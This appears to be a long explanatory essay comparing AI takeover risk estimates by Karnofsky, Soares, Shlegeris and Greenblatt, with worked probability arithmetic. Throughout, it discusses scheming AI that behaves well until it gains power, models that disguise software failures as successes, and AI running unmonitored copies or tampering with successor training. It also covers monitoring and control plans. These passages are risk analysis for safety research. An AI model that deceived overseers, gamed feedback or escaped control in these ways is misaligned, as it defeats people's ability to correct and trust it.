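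Much depends on how accurate the scores are. If an automatic test scores software that a model writes, the model can earn a high score by writing good software or by tricking the test, and each time a trick works, training makes tricks more likely. Karnofsky thinks companies could make the scores very accurate with moderate spending on known ideas, such as splitting a task into parts that people can check or having AI systems criticise one another's work.

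Even with perfect scores, the model might learn either to "do what the supervisor is hoping for" or to "do whatever gets the highest score". Karnofsky hopes the first comes more naturally to a model trained on a vast amount of human writing, because people use that idea all the time. The same writing includes the idea of fooling a supervisor, but if the model is only about as clever as its auditors, its attempts might fail often enough for training to discourage them.

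Karnofsky also distinguishes two ways of scoring an AI's work on a long task. A company could let the AI take many steps that nobody watches or understands and score only the result, or people could approve each step. He expects scoring by results to play a big part in training the most powerful systems, but it gives an AI more opportunity to gain from deception. Approving each step can still teach an AI to do what people think they want instead of what they really want, which he considers a smaller danger.

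Finally, a capable AI might become a "maximiser" that pursues some ambitious goal as far as it can. Karnofsky calls this an open question and says only that current training methods are not clearly set up to produce one. He thought the most direct path from the models of 2023 to AI that transforms the world looked fairly favourable on all these points, because those models had a great deal of pretraining and only "tiny amounts of reinforcement learning" on top of it. But he guessed that the situation would get worse.

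Karnofsky lists three precautions that would need luck to work, but no breakthrough. Developers could train AI "watchdogs" to argue that other AI systems are dangerous, while people investigate a random sample of the arguments in depth so that training rewards the sound ones. They could search hard for situations in which a model misbehaves and train it to stop. They could also train a model on readings of its internal states, for example by penalising signs of dishonesty, though a clever enough model might learn to disguise those states.

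These precautions work better if a scheming AI makes mistakes, and a commenter on one of Karnofsky's later posts argued that it would make many. If an algorithm is right two-thirds of the time, running it *k* times and taking the most common answer makes the chance of error shrink exponentially with *k*. The errors of neural networks shrink much more slowly, roughly as *k*^(−α), where *k* is the factor by which developers increase computing power and α is less than 1. If α were 0.5, cutting the error rate from 5% to 0.1% would take 2,500 times as much computing power. The commenter saw no reason to expect an AI to be nearly perfect at deception when developers cannot make it nearly perfect at its intended job.

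Karnofsky replied that humans are unreliable too, yet some work undercover or carry out coups. These people mostly follow a simple rule, such as being pleasant except in the rare situation where hostility would succeed, and others explain away many of their slips. This seems a strong reply, because an AI following such a rule would need little difficult deception until it acted.

### Keeping misaligned AI rare

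One safe system does not stop somebody else from building a dangerous one. Developers may move on to more advanced AI for which the precautions no longer work, and as the technology gets cheaper, careless or malicious people will be able to build it. In the second stage of Karnofsky's story, people use safe human-level-ish AI to deal with both dangers.

This AI mainly provides labour. In *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an 80,000 Hours podcast interview recorded in July 2025, Karnofsky said that a few months could yield thousands or millions of person-years of work. For example, a million copies of an AI running at ten times human speed would do 2.5 million years of work in three months. But no single line of thought would get further than one person could take it in two and a half years, so the copies would help most with research that people can divide into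 many separate pieces. Karnofsky considers interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network, especially suitable.

The same labour could speed up work on more dangerous AI, as Wei Dai worried in 2013. Karnofsky answers that safety research does not have to keep up for long, because one decisive result might be enough. Researchers might find a cheap alignment method that keeps working as AI becomes more capable. They might demonstrate the danger so convincingly that governments impose strict standards and monitor AI projects. Or AI might become so good at finding and patching security holes that people could contain even extremely capable systems. Aligned AI systems would then greatly outnumber misaligned ones and could help keep it that way.

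Rob Wiblin, who conducted the interview for 80,000 Hours, objected that the most reckless company might have the best model, in which case the others' precautions would hardly matter. Karnofsky replied that the side with most of the resources usually wins, and that police forces keep order even though criminals ignore the rules that bind the police. He hopes the reckless companies will be behind the careful ones and admits there is a problem if they aren't. The comparison with the police also assumes that no single criminal can do unlimited damage. Wiblin thought biological weapons were the most likely exception, and Karnofsky answered that this exception is so far only theoretical.

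### Who has to prove what

Karnofsky thinks "luck could be enough" should be the strong default, and that people who are sure of doom should have to argue against it. He reasons that nobody should be certain of a specific event without strong arguments. A takeover is a fairly specific event, and many other outcomes are possible under the minimal-dignity conditions.

It is fair to put the burden of proof on someone who claims certainty, but that does much less to support Karnofsky's estimate of a "more than 10%" chance of avoiding takeover. Someone who puts the chance of takeover at 95% isn't certain of it but still disagrees with him. To show that this person is wrong, Karnofsky needs evidence about how AI training and politics are likely to go.

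Whether survival or takeover seems like the more specific outcome also depends on how one describes them. Soares has written that success requires clearing technical, political and moral hurdles, so that "we need a lot of things to go right". Described that way, survival is the specific outcome. Instrumental convergence supports him to some extent, because it implies that many different mistakes in training could lead to the same outcome. Someone else could make takeover look just as specific by listing everything that has to happen before an AI takes over.

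A commenter on "Success without dignity" agreed that the burden of proof lay with the pessimists but thought the default was much weaker than Karnofsky did. The commenter argued that people who introduce a revolutionary technology have almost never shown much foresight about its long-term effects, citing social media companies, which did little to address the harm they might do to society, and the food industry's part in obesity. Because humanity has never seemed in control of technological progress, the commenter wrote, a good outcome would take a radical change for the better, not merely the absence of a catastrophe. The commenter thought this justified at least moderate pessimism, though probably less than Yudkowsky's, and doubted that anyone could make much progress by arguing about defaults.

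Karnofsky largely agrees about how badly people will behave. He expects the handling of AI risk to look like a "dumpster fire", with standards that companies can game and reckless people inside even the best labs. But he thinks most successful human projects look like that up close, and cites the eradication of smallpox and the fall in the price of solar power. A bed net with holes may still prevent malaria. He later told 80,000 Hours that much of the policy response to COVID made no sense, but vaccines arrived quickly and greatly reduced the danger.

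These examples show that poorly handled problems can end well, but in most of them people could fail for years and try again, which Yudkowsky says they can't do on the first critical try. Nobody has exploded a nuclear weapon outside a test since 1945. This is Karnofsky's best example, because a large nuclear war might also have been beyond repair. But any record of past technologies is biased towards good outcomes, because nobody would be alive to record one that had wiped out humanity.

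### Three objections, each less likely than not

Karnofsky names three main arguments for thinking his picture hopeless:

- **A fast jump.** AI might become far more capable than its supervisors so quickly that they never get to use safe human-level-ish systems.
- **Ambitious aims.** It might be very hard to build even human-level-ish AI without giving it ambitious aims that its developers did not intend.
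- **Strong offence.** A few misaligned systems might be able to cause a catastrophe even if aligned ones greatly outnumber them.

Karnofsky considers each plausible but less than 50% likely. He is least comfortable about speed, because he thinks there may be only months between human-level-ish AI and far more capable AI, though he hopes that would be enough time for a great deal of work. If AI starts to improve AI, the result might be mainly more systems or mainly cleverer ones. More systems would be easier to keep safe, but he thinks cleverer ones are more likely.

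Karnofsky did not combine the three figures himself, but they can be combined by assuming that the objections are independent, that any one of them would mean takeover if true, and that nothing else would cause takeover. If each objection had a 50% probability, the chance of avoiding takeover would be 0.5³, or 12.5%. He puts each one below 50%, so the chance should be a little higher, which agrees with his "more than 10%".

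Without independence, the chance can lie anywhere between 1 − 3*q* (or zero, if that is negative) and 1 − *q*.

| Probability of each objection | Lowest chance of avoiding takeover | Chance if independent | Highest chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 12.5% | 50% |
| 40% | 0% | 21.6% | 60% |
| 30% | 10% | 34.3% | 70% |
| 20% | 40% | 51.2% | 80% |

The chance that all three objections are false is higher if they tend to be true or false together. For example, each objection might have an 80% chance of being true if alignment is hard and a 20% chance if it is easy. If hard and easy are equally likely, each objection still has a 50% chance overall, but the chance that all three are false is 26%, compared with 12.5% if they were independent. Some correlation of this kind is plausible, because a fast jump would also give a few misaligned systems a better chance of overpowering everyone else.

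The chance of avoiding takeover is lower when one objection tends to be true where another is false. If AI improves slowly, there is no fast jump, but many more people have time to get hold of powerful systems, and some may use them recklessly. In the extreme case, strong offence would be a problem exactly when there was no fast jump. One of these two objections would then always be true, so the chance of avoiding takeover would be zero even though each was only 50% likely. Showing that each objection is less than 50% likely is therefore not enough to guarantee any chance of avoiding takeover. To guarantee a chance above 10%, however the objections are related, the three probabilities must add up to less than 90%.

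The assumptions could also make the estimated chance of survival too low, because a fast jump would make alignment harder without making failure certain. The estimate could instead be too high if the list leaves out other causes of takeover.

### Soares on ambitious aims

In late 2022, Karnofsky and Soares debated in writing Soares's case that even human-level AI tends to acquire dangerous aims. Karnofsky's write-up, *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty*, which Soares reviewed, centres on an imaginary training run that Karnofsky chose to be simple and unusually safe. Developers build a model about a thousand times the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and pretraining alone makes it able to do a top alignment researcher's work. They then use about ten episodes of reinforcement learning to make it act exactly like one particular researcher, Alice. Both men agreed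 that a fully faithful imitation of Alice would be safe, but disagreed about whether an imperfect one would be.

Soares argued that the model would start with shallow patterns, such as Alice examining one neuron and then the next. These patterns stop helping once Alice has examined every neuron and has to work out how they fit together, which nobody has done before. To predict what she does then, the model needs the general habits that let people make progress on unfamiliar problems, including gathering knowledge and resources for later use, removing obstacles, and rethinking what they are trying to achieve. Soares argued that the model's research would be aimless and useless without these habits, but that a model with them would be well on the way to seeking power, because they serve almost any goal.

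The model would also have to learn that Alice does not do obviously terrible things, which Soares thought would take far more training. Alice does not murder people for their money, but neither would a sensible person who secretly wanted to conquer the world, so her behaviour gives the model little reason to learn her actual motives. The difference gets worse in new situations, because a model that is bad at removing obstacles can detect that it is stuck and improve, whereas nothing similar corrects a model whose restraint is faulty. Soares was about 85% confident that useful research and danger go together in this way.

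Karnofsky thought a realistic amount of training might be enough to teach an AI to avoid egregious acts. He also doubted that good research requires so much reflection, and could imagine a system that was excellent at alignment research but "dumb in many ways". He said that with a lot more thought, he might become 70% confident in Soares's view. Soares said his own confidence came from a game he played in his head, in which one player describes how the AI goes wrong and the other names training data that would have prevented it. Soares thought he would win, but Karnofsky had no way to check this.

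Karnofsky and Soares agreed on what the answer would mean. If the imaginary training run had at least a 20% chance of producing safe and powerful AI, Karnofsky would think humanity might get lucky, because more realistic methods share some of the run's advantages. At 10% or less, he would think humanity needed major advances in interpretability, oversight or training methods. If 70% confidence in Soares's view leaves a 30% chance of a safe result, Karnofsky could have reached that confidence and still thought luck might be enough, since 30% is above his 20% threshold.

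Soares added that this argument was only one reason for his very high estimate of doom. He saw several separate ways to fail, any one of which would be enough. In the calculation above, putting ambitious aims at 85% and leaving the other two objections at 50% gives a chance of success of 0.15 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 4%. Ten independent dangers with a 50% chance each would leave about a 0.1% chance. A person can therefore reach a near-zero estimate of success without being very sure of any single danger. But this requires many independent dangers, and their independence is doubtful because one good method for controlling an AI's goals might remove several of them.

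Karnofsky also proposed a test, under which Soares should change his mind if AI systems trained by roughly the methods of 2023, and still silly in many ways, become the main contributors to alignment papers that seriously address the problem. Karnofsky would change his own mind if AI systems were often lead authors of work as interesting as an average paper in *Science* or *Nature* but produced no comparable work on alignment. Soares was less optimistic that this test would give a clear result, because he thinks much of the alignment research that other people admire is obviously hopeless.

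### A plan or a playbook

In June 2023 Karnofsky said his view implied that people who want to help reduce AI risk need a playbook, a set of measures that each improve the odds somewhat even if people neglect the others. He contrasted this with starting a company, which takes a plan because doing nothing will certainly fail and several things all have to go right.

He listed measures in four areas:

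- **Alignment research.** One convincing example of a model that hid its misbehaviour could greatly strengthen the case for regulation.
- **Standards and monitoring.** Even a voluntary standard full of loopholes could make companies hesitate to release models that they cannot show to be safe.
- **A careful AI company.** A company that cared more about safety than its competitors could work out practices for them to copy, and a lead of several months would let it use AI for a great deal of safety research.
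- **Information security.** Better protection could add months to the time a thief needs to steal a powerful model.

A plan that needs every measure to work is much less likely to succeed than a playbook in which any one measure could be enough. Suppose four independent measures each have a 20% chance of working. If success needs all four, its chance is 0.16%, and doubling one measure's chance raises this only to 0.32%. If any one is enough, the chance is 59%, and the same doubling raises it to 69%. Karnofsky's story falls between these cases because developers must first build safe human-level-ish AI, but after that any of several developments could make misaligned AI rare.

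Karnofsky acknowledged that the measures could backfire. A standard might slow down careful companies and let careless ones overtake them. He considered helping an AI company the riskiest measure, because such companies could do almost unlimited harm and outsiders find it hard to tell whether their leaders will avoid it. He also disclosed that his wife was president of Anthropic and owned a significant share of it.

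Karnofsky contrasted his outlook with the belief that nothing matters except buying time and finding brilliant people with unexpected ideas. He suspected that this belief suits people who would rather do theoretical research than deal with regulators and public relations. Even if he is right about their motives, their view of the odds could still be correct.

A commenter also argued for the playbook on the grounds that disasters short of extinction can serve as warnings. The bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki arguably led to better arms control. Businesses also have reason to avoid smaller disasters. Uber's self-driving division, for example, never really recovered after one of its cars killed a pedestrian. Karnofsky agreed that companies would reduce some of the risk for commercial reasons, but worried that a lot of risk would remain when those reasons ran out.

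### Reinforcement learning since 2023

The leading models are no longer trained with only "tiny amounts of reinforcement learning." In a later review of *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty*, a reader wondered why Karnofsky had expected a small amount to be enough, and suggested that the importance of reinforcement learning was less obvious before OpenAI's o1 and o3 models. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, reports that OpenAI increased the computing power for pretraining about a millionfold between GPT-1 and GPT-4. Developers have made little progress with that kind of scaling since, and have instead added large amounts of reinforcement learning after pretraining.

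The amount of computing power used for reinforcement learning, relative to pretraining, varies widely between models. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) puts it at 3.75% for R1-Zero, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. xAI says it ran reinforcement learning for its Grok 4 model "at pretraining scale" on a cluster of 200,000 chips. The proportion may well keep rising, since *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) estimates that the most efficient share for reinforcement learning grows with the total computing budget. But the research group Epoch AI cautions that there is little data on scaling reinforcement learning.

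Companies also spend heavily on the simulated settings where models practise tasks. Barber and Denain describe these as central to training at the leading companies, and cite a September 2025 news report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on them within a year. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a paper on models from the Chinese company Xiaomi, reports that reinforcement learning on the larger model cost $2.6 million. The average attempt at a task was 110,000 to 150,000 tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) long, about as much text as a novel.

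Karnofsky has become more hopeful. He told 80,000 Hours that he had always expected reinforcement learning to become important, but had adjusted too much for it. He had imagined companies telling an AI to make money by any means, letting it work for a very long time, and rewarding it based on the result. Such training would teach an AI that gaining power leads to reward. Instead, companies mostly used fairly short tasks with clear results, especially in coding, and got further with them than he had expected. He compared the resulting AI to someone who has spent their whole life as a software engineer, and who may have learned to cheat and play office politics but probably not to want to take over the world.

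Karnofsky's optimism now depends on the kind of reinforcement learning used, whereas in 2023 it depended partly on how little was used. The change is reasonable, because a million short coding exercises may well be safer than a hundred attempts to get rich by any means. It also means that how long and open-ended the tasks are matters. He expected tasks to grow longer, possibly to days, while staying within programming and AI research. Attempts as long as a novel fit that forecast, but they give an AI more unsupervised steps than the training he called favourable in 2023.

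The accuracy of feedback has been disappointing. Karnofsky said models asked to write software sometimes knowingly disguise a failure as a success, probably because training had rewarded results that merely scored well. As of July 2025, he had not seen models try to acquire money for themselves or set up copies that nobody could shut down, and he thought they were too unreliable to be hiding such attempts. He also said the best strategy for a scheming AI might be to behave perfectly until people had put it in charge of nearly everything. If so, good behaviour will become weaker evidence of safety as models become more reliable.

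In early 2025, Karnofsky wrote a private document called "Less Dignity, More Hope" that summarized how his views had changed. He had lost confidence in society, mainly because even moderate attempts to regulate AI had met with great hostility, but he had become more confident about the technical situation. By July 2025, researchers had had about two and a half years to study models clever enough to show early forms of the alignment problem but not to take over, whereas some earlier writers had expected AI to go from the level of a foolish human to that of Einstein almost at once.

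80,000 Hours's summary of the interview says Karnofsky gives roughly even odds of things going well if humanity stays reckless. In the interview, he said there would "probably" be a happy ending even if people did a horrible job. Neither statement can be used to measure how much his view has changed since 2023, when he gave only a lower bound and counted any future without a takeover as a success. By the time of the interview, he had also joined Anthropic, and Wiblin put the Karnofsky family's financial stake in the company at tens or possibly hundreds of millions of dollars. Karnofsky called the concern about bias legitimate and said people should examine his arguments rather than trust him.

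## Greenblatt's risk estimates for five levels of effort

Early in 2023, around the time Karnofsky published "Success without dignity", Buck Shlegeris gave a talk in San Francisco on how a company might align very powerful AI if it had to do so soon. In his scenario, much of which he took from Karnofsky, an imaginary company called Magma is close to having AI that would transform the world. The AI may take over if Magma uses it as fully as it can, but if Magma leaves it unused, a less careful developer may soon cause a catastrophe with its own system.

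Shlegeris described his job as making one particular year or two go well. At the start of that period, AI would not yet matter much, and by the end the economy might be doubling every month, too fast for people to follow. In between, Magma would use its AI for much the same things as in Karnofsky's story, such as alignment research and fixing weak computer security.

### A plan that would probably work

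The plan begins with the same kind of training that Karnofsky assumed. Shlegeris saw two ways this training could lead to a takeover by a model that had looked good. People might misjudge the model's work because it had information about the consequences that they lacked. Or the model might behave well only until it had real power, which Karnofsky called the King Lear problem, after the king who gives his kingdom to the two daughters who flatter him.

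Magma would address the first problem by using its existing AI to help people judge the new AI's work. It would address the second by staging situations in which the model seemed to have a chance of seizing power, then training it based on how it responded. It would also train models to report suspicious behaviour by other copies, and keep them away from decisions where one bad answer could be catastrophic. None of these measures is guaranteed to work. In theory, it is easier to recognise a staged situation than to build a convincing one, so a clever enough model would recognise the staging. Shlegeris thought the developers might still fool the model in practice, since they control everything it sees and can try as often as they like.

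The plan does not require the AI to be aligned. Shlegeris thought humanity could plausibly survive even if AI systems wanted to kill people, as long as those systems failed. He pointed out that many rulers stay in power in countries where many people hate them, because it is hard to organise a coup when anyone you approach might be an informer.

He also imagined the AI doing a trillion person-years of work within a year. That is about 170 times the size of today's workforce of six billion (in the talk he said twelve, apparently by mistake). A workforce that large ought to be able to take over if its members cooperated, so he thought one of the biggest open questions was how well they could coordinate. Microsoft's new Bing chatbot had made him more hopeful, because it seemed useful but unable to keep up a long deception. A much stronger version might still be too erratic to plot, and a few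 months of its help could be very valuable.

In an introduction he later added to the talk, Shlegeris put the chance of a takeover at 10–20% if companies followed this kind of plan and deployed such AI within ten years. He did not calculate the figure. It fits his argument that the precautions would make a coup hard but that nobody could show they made it hard enough. His overall estimate of doom at the time of the talk was about 25%, and he said it fluctuated wildly from day to day.

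### Why a good chance of success can be unacceptable

Shlegeris wrote the introduction because he regretted his attitude in the talk, which he now considered "way too blasé". He kept the plan and the estimate but took back the suggestion that a 10–20% risk was tolerable. He thought no company had the right to impose such a risk on the world, and that getting the benefits of AI a decade sooner could not justify it.

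He gave two reasons for losing sight of this. His own estimate of the danger had once been much higher, so 10–20% felt low by comparison. He also spent a lot of time arguing with people who were more pessimistic, and got into the habit of defending the plan's chances. He noticed the error mostly through conversations with Ryan Greenblatt and Beth Barnes, who was developing safety standards for AI companies. His plan would probably not have met the standards Barnes had in mind.

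An 80–90% chance of avoiding takeover is much higher than Yudkowsky's estimate, but still far too low for a company to accept if it has any alternative. If the plan carries a 15% risk of takeover and standing aside leaves a 40% risk from rivals, Magma makes the world safer by going ahead. But if governments could hold the risk from rivals to 1%, going ahead would make a takeover fifteen times as likely. Shlegeris therefore thought the plan made sense only for a developer in "exceptionally dire circumstances", after a massive failure of coordination.

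He had come to think that people worried about takeover should perhaps aim for an overall risk of 1%. Companies could automate research over a decade instead of a year, and they could look for stronger arguments for safety than their systems' good behaviour in tests. Cutting the risk from 10% to 1% multiplies the odds of success by eleven. He still wanted developers to have his plan ready because he expected many of them to do something riskier.

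In the talk, he had distinguished "high dignity" failures, in which a company uses the best methods available and loses control anyway, from "low dignity" failures, in which hardly anyone tries. He found both plausible, and said he might be making a terrible mistake by assuming that companies would act reasonably, an assumption the 10–20% estimate depends on.

### The five plans

Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, removed the assumption by estimating the risk separately for different levels of effort. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, October 2025) orders five plans by how much political will each one needs, from a strong international agreement (Plan A) to almost no effort (Plan E, which the title omits).

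In Greenblatt's plans, lead time is how long a leading developer can spend on safety before a rival catches up. A handoff is when people leave further safety research and decisions to AI systems they judge trustworthy enough.

| Plan | Political will assumed | Lead time | What people do with it | Risk of AI takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Strong international cooperation | About 10 years | Extensive safety work while AI improves slowly and under control | 7% |
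| B | The US government secures time for safety | 1–3 years | Concentrated safety work | Between A and D |
| C | The leading company is willing to spend its lead | 2–9 months | Work on misalignment, then a quick and possibly "janky" handoff | Between A and D |
| D | A small team inside the company, with little support from its leaders | Little, if any | Use limited computing power to get safety research out of AI and prepare a handoff that is plausibly safe | 45% |
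| E | Almost nobody makes a serious effort | Little, if any | Try to increase political will | 75% |

*The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, a 2026 forum post by the head of a think tank, cites the 45% takeover risk for Plan D and describes the plan as roughly today's world, with maybe ten people inside each company trying to get safety measures adopted. On that reading, Greenblatt gives a 55% chance of avoiding takeover if things go on much as they are, and a 25% chance without those ten people. Karnofsky's "more than 10%" for a minimal-dignity future is compatible with both estimates.

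The odds of success are 1 to 3 under Plan E, about 1.2 to 1 under Plan D and about 13 to 1 under Plan A. Going from E to D multiplies the odds by 3.7, and going from D to A multiplies them by another 10.9. Plan D is close to the steepest part of the logistic success curve. Together, the same two multipliers would raise Yudkowsky's 0.1% chance of success to only about 3.8%.

The percentages are personal judgements and, like the earlier estimates, do not come from data or a tested model. The think tank's head calls them tentative, and trusts Greenblatt partly because Greenblatt has forecast AI capabilities well. That record is some evidence about when dangerous systems will arrive, but much weaker evidence about whether ten years of safety work would leave a risk of 7% or 20%.

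A world that agrees to slow down for ten years would presumably use each year more carefully than a company rushing to stay ahead, so the drop in risk from 45% to 7% reflects both the extra time and the greater care. A participant in a related forum discussion reported an attempt to survey respected researchers on how the chance of success rises with the years spent. Such a survey could show whether others share Greenblatt's judgement, though their answers would also be judgements.

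### How a company might spend a few months

Plan C, like Karnofsky's story, relies on AI to do most of the work during a lead of a few months. Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen worked out the details in a rough draft. According to *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*, they assume that a responsible company is 1 to 12 months ahead and that its leaders are willing to slow down for several months at great cost. The *AI 2040 Plan A thread* lists both among the writers of a 2026 scenario, which defines its plans differently.

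The company first prepares while its AI is still too weak to be a major threat. Once AI has tripled the effective labour going into AI research, the company has to treat scheming, where an AI secretly works against it, as a serious possibility. By then the AI is also very useful for safety research. The company keeps making the AI more capable until it could do both AI development and safety research in place of people, if it were aligned well enough. The company then stops increasing the AI's capabilities and uses most of its lead over competitors to make the AI trustworthy.

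The draft recommends stopping this late because stronger AI speeds up safety work more, and researchers can study a system closer to the one they will have to trust. Waiting carries some risk of losing control along the way. For a company with a longer lead, the draft recommends stopping earlier, since the company could do so and still have enough time at the end.

Greenblatt wants the AI at the handoff to be aligned, wise and competent enough to build successors that are better in all three respects, and then to manage other risks. If it falls a little short, its successors may be worse, and people will no longer be supervising closely enough to notice. This standard is hard to meet in a few months, especially because the company must keep some of its lead for the AI to use afterwards.

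Rivals would still be catching up after the handoff. If the company had found a way to align AI that took few resources, it could give the method away, and most rivals would probably use it. If the method took many, the AI would have to stay ahead of every rival, persuade governments to restrict them, or sabotage them.

Greenblatt and Larsen also consider the option of a company letting its rivals overtake it. A company that stopped making its AI more capable could put all its resources into safety, share the results, and show governments that it was serious. They think this might look like the obviously moral choice in hindsight, but that chief executives would be very unlikely to agree to it and that rivals might not use the results.

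In their draft, the two warn of Plan C that "arguably the most likely outcome of this plan is misaligned AI takeover", and they expect real companies to do something much less reasonable. This is hard to reconcile with Greenblatt's 2025 figures, which put the risk at 45% under Plan D and lower under Plan C. The statements don't strictly contradict each other, because the most likely of several outcomes can have a probability below one half, and the draft defines Plan C somewhat differently. But the 2025 figures give a more optimistic picture of Plan C than Greenblatt gave the following year.

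Shlegeris's 10–20% is most comparable to Plan C, because Magma, like the company in that plan, is fairly responsible and has something to spare. It isn't directly comparable to his February 2026 estimate of roughly 35% for takeover, which also covers careless companies.

### What ten people can do

In Plan D, the company's leaders are not willing to slow down. Greenblatt has warned that once AI systems write much of a company's code, they could run unmonitored copies of themselves on its computers, or tamper with the training of later models so that those models serve them instead of the company. Work might move so fast that people would be wrong even about which programs had been running.

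*Ten people on the inside* considers two versions of such a future. In one, a single careless company is clearly ahead. In the other, many companies have powerful AI at the same time, and some of them are very likely careless. The post argues that ten people who care about misalignment could substantially reduce the risk from a careless company. They could not order every engineer to work differently, so the post recommends research on oversight methods that a single team can mostly run by itself.

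Ten people cannot give the company much extra time, but they can monitor some of what its AI does, collect evidence of misbehaviour and use a small share of the computing power for safety research. If their evidence is convincing enough, the leaders might move the company towards Plan C. In the second version, where many companies are at a similar level, one team's good work does not directly affect the other companies.

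### Combining the plans into one risk

The overall risk is the sum of the risks under each plan, each multiplied by the probability that the world ends up in that plan. The probabilities in the following table are invented for the example, and so are the risks for Plans B and C.

| Plan | Probability of the plan (invented) | Risk under the plan | Contribution to overall risk, in percentage points |
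|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 7% | 0.7 |
| B | 10% | 15% (invented) | 1.5 |
| C | 20% | 30% (invented) | 6.0 |
| D | 40% | 45% | 18.0 |
| E | 20% | 75% | 15.0 |
| All | 100% | | 41.2 |

The overall risk is about 41%, and four-fifths of it comes from Plans D and E. The invented risks for Plans B and C have fairly little effect on the total, which would still be between 36% and 47% if each of them were anywhere from 7% to 45%.

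Moving ten percentage points of probability from E to D lowers the overall risk by 0.1 × (75 − 45), or 3.0 points. Moving ten points from D to A lowers it by 0.1 × (45 − 7), or 3.8 points. These gains depend only on the difference in risk between the two plans, not on the invented figures. Per point of probability, an agreement among governments therefore lowers the risk by only about a quarter more than getting a few serious people into a company that would otherwise have none.

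Moving a point of probability from E to D is a better use of effort than moving one from D to A if it is at least 1.3 times as easy. It very likely is easier, since one company can hire ten people, while Plan A needs rival governments to make and enforce an agreement. The comparison is also sensitive to small changes in the estimates. In 2026 Greenblatt put the risk under a redefined Plan A at 19%. With that figure, the gain from moving from D to A falls to 2.6 points, which is less than the gain from moving from E to D if E stays at 75%.

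### Why Greenblatt favours C and D

Greenblatt concludes that most effort should go into Plans C and D, and he stresses how much depends on the staff and leaders of AI companies. The focus on Plans C and D can follow from weighing the risk within each plan by the plan's probability. For example, if better methods cut the risk within Plan D from 45% to 35%, the overall risk would fall by four points. Removing all the risk within Plan A would lower the overall risk by only 0.7 points, because Plan A is unlikely to happen and already carries little risk.

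Plan E has the highest risk, but there is nobody inside the company to use a better method. The sensible response is to increase political will, which moves the world out of Plan E. Work for Plan D is also likely to help in Plan C, where the same kind of team has more time, more computing power and leaders who listen.

Greenblatt's advice is about where an additional person or dollar does the most good. It doesn't imply that Plan C or D would be a good outcome, and someone could follow it while thinking that a government that allowed a 45% risk was behaving abominably. Shlegeris had taken much the same position when he said his plan was not what humanity deserves but kept working on it.

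*Plan 1 and Plan 2* argues that anyone who opposes an international halt to the race should compare it with what happens by default, not with the optimistic case in which the United States spends its whole lead on safety. In the example, the average risk over Plans B to E is 45%, three times the risk under Plan B alone. Plan A can therefore be far better than what people should expect without an agreement, even if it looks hardly better than a well-run American effort.

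### Critics on both sides

Some critics think even the high-effort plans are much riskier than Greenblatt estimates. Like Yudkowsky, they think most researchers avoid the hard parts of alignment, so they expect a controlled slowdown to go badly by giving people more years to work on the wrong problems. A critic with this view might put the risk at 90% under Plan A and 99% under Plan D. Making Plan A ten percentage points more likely and Plan D ten points less likely would then lower the overall risk by less than one percentage point.

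In one forum exchange, a critic said they knew of no path to solving alignment that consisted mostly of ordinary machine-learning research. The critic added that anyone who did should write it down and ask a foundation to pay every capable researcher to start at once. The respondent rejected the idea that alignment requires a fixed amount of work, arguing that preventing the most flagrant misalignment, such as AI that deliberately makes safety tests misleading, lowers the risk once AI is dangerous, even if deeper problems remain. The respondent said people would eventually need to hand over most near-term decisions to AI after that.

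This reply explains why partial success is worth something, and it is hard to see how Plans C and D could work otherwise. But much then depends on the handoff. The critics' deeper problems become the question of whether the AI has good judgement on matters that people cannot check, which is close to what Wei Dai asked about philosophy in 2013.

Shlegeris has moved away from these critics. The head of the think tank quotes him as saying that five years earlier he thought solving misalignment would take a brilliant fundamental insight. He now thinks people know of about forty measures, none of which seems very hard, that would probably remove much of the problem. But he has also become far more pessimistic about how many of them companies have the time or desire to carry out. Someone who agrees with him will expect a large difference in risk between Plans D and A, as Greenblatt does, because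 on his view the methods exist and whether companies use them depends on political will.

Others think the low-effort plans are much safer. Some of them believe in "alignment by default", the idea that ordinary AI development will produce systems that are aligned well enough. *Different senses of alignment by default* distinguishes this from a more moderate view it calls "tractable alignment", which holds that ordinary development is not enough but that some mixture of targeted research, plausible new policies and more concern among company staff can prevent a catastrophe. Greenblatt's figures fit the moderate view fairly well, since the estimated risk is high without effort and much lower with it.

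A believer in alignment by default might put the risk at 5% under Plan E and 4% under Plan D. Moving ten points of probability from Plan E to Plan D would then lower the overall risk by only a tenth of a point, and a ten-year slowdown would look like a large sacrifice for almost no benefit. Greenblatt's table cannot refute this view, because his 75% for Plan E already reflects his own view of what ordinary training produces, just as the pessimists' 99% reflects theirs. Both groups could accept his arithmetic and disagree only about the numbers that go into it.

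The head of the think tank makes a different objection, that the framework treats political will as fixed when people could be working to change it. This is somewhat unfair to Plan E, where raising political will is the main activity, but it applies to the advice to concentrate on Plans C and D. If political will is easy to raise, doing so could be worth more than preparing for scenarios where it is low.

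There is fairly good evidence that companies fall short of known practice. SaferAI, which rates how AI companies manage risk, gave its highest score, 35%, to Anthropic. A company that adopted the best practices found anywhere in the industry would have scored 59%. So a company could improve a lot without any new research, although these scores cannot be converted into a chance of avoiding takeover.

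The evidence that political will can be raised quickly is weaker. By mid-2026, forty members of the US Congress, about 7%, had publicly discussed human-level AI or loss of control, and the number had been doubling roughly every five and a half months. If that continued, all 535 members would be discussing it within 21 months. But discussing a danger takes much less commitment than voting for a costly slowdown, and the think tank's head counted only about three members at the most committed level. The same post cites a study in which ten-minute doorstep conversations, one of the most effective known methods of persuasion, shifted attitudes by only about 0.08 standard deviations.

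According to the post, policymakers need to hear the same message many times from independent people, and the field has too few people delivering it. US organisations working on AI governance employ about 3.6 researchers for every advocate, and the post suggests equal numbers or even three advocates for every researcher. The writer runs an organisation that does this kind of advocacy and asks readers to discount the argument for that reason. Even with that discount, the field probably hasn't yet found out how much political will it could create, because most of its people study policy and few talk to policymakers.

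## "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" and whether lessons from weaker AI carry over

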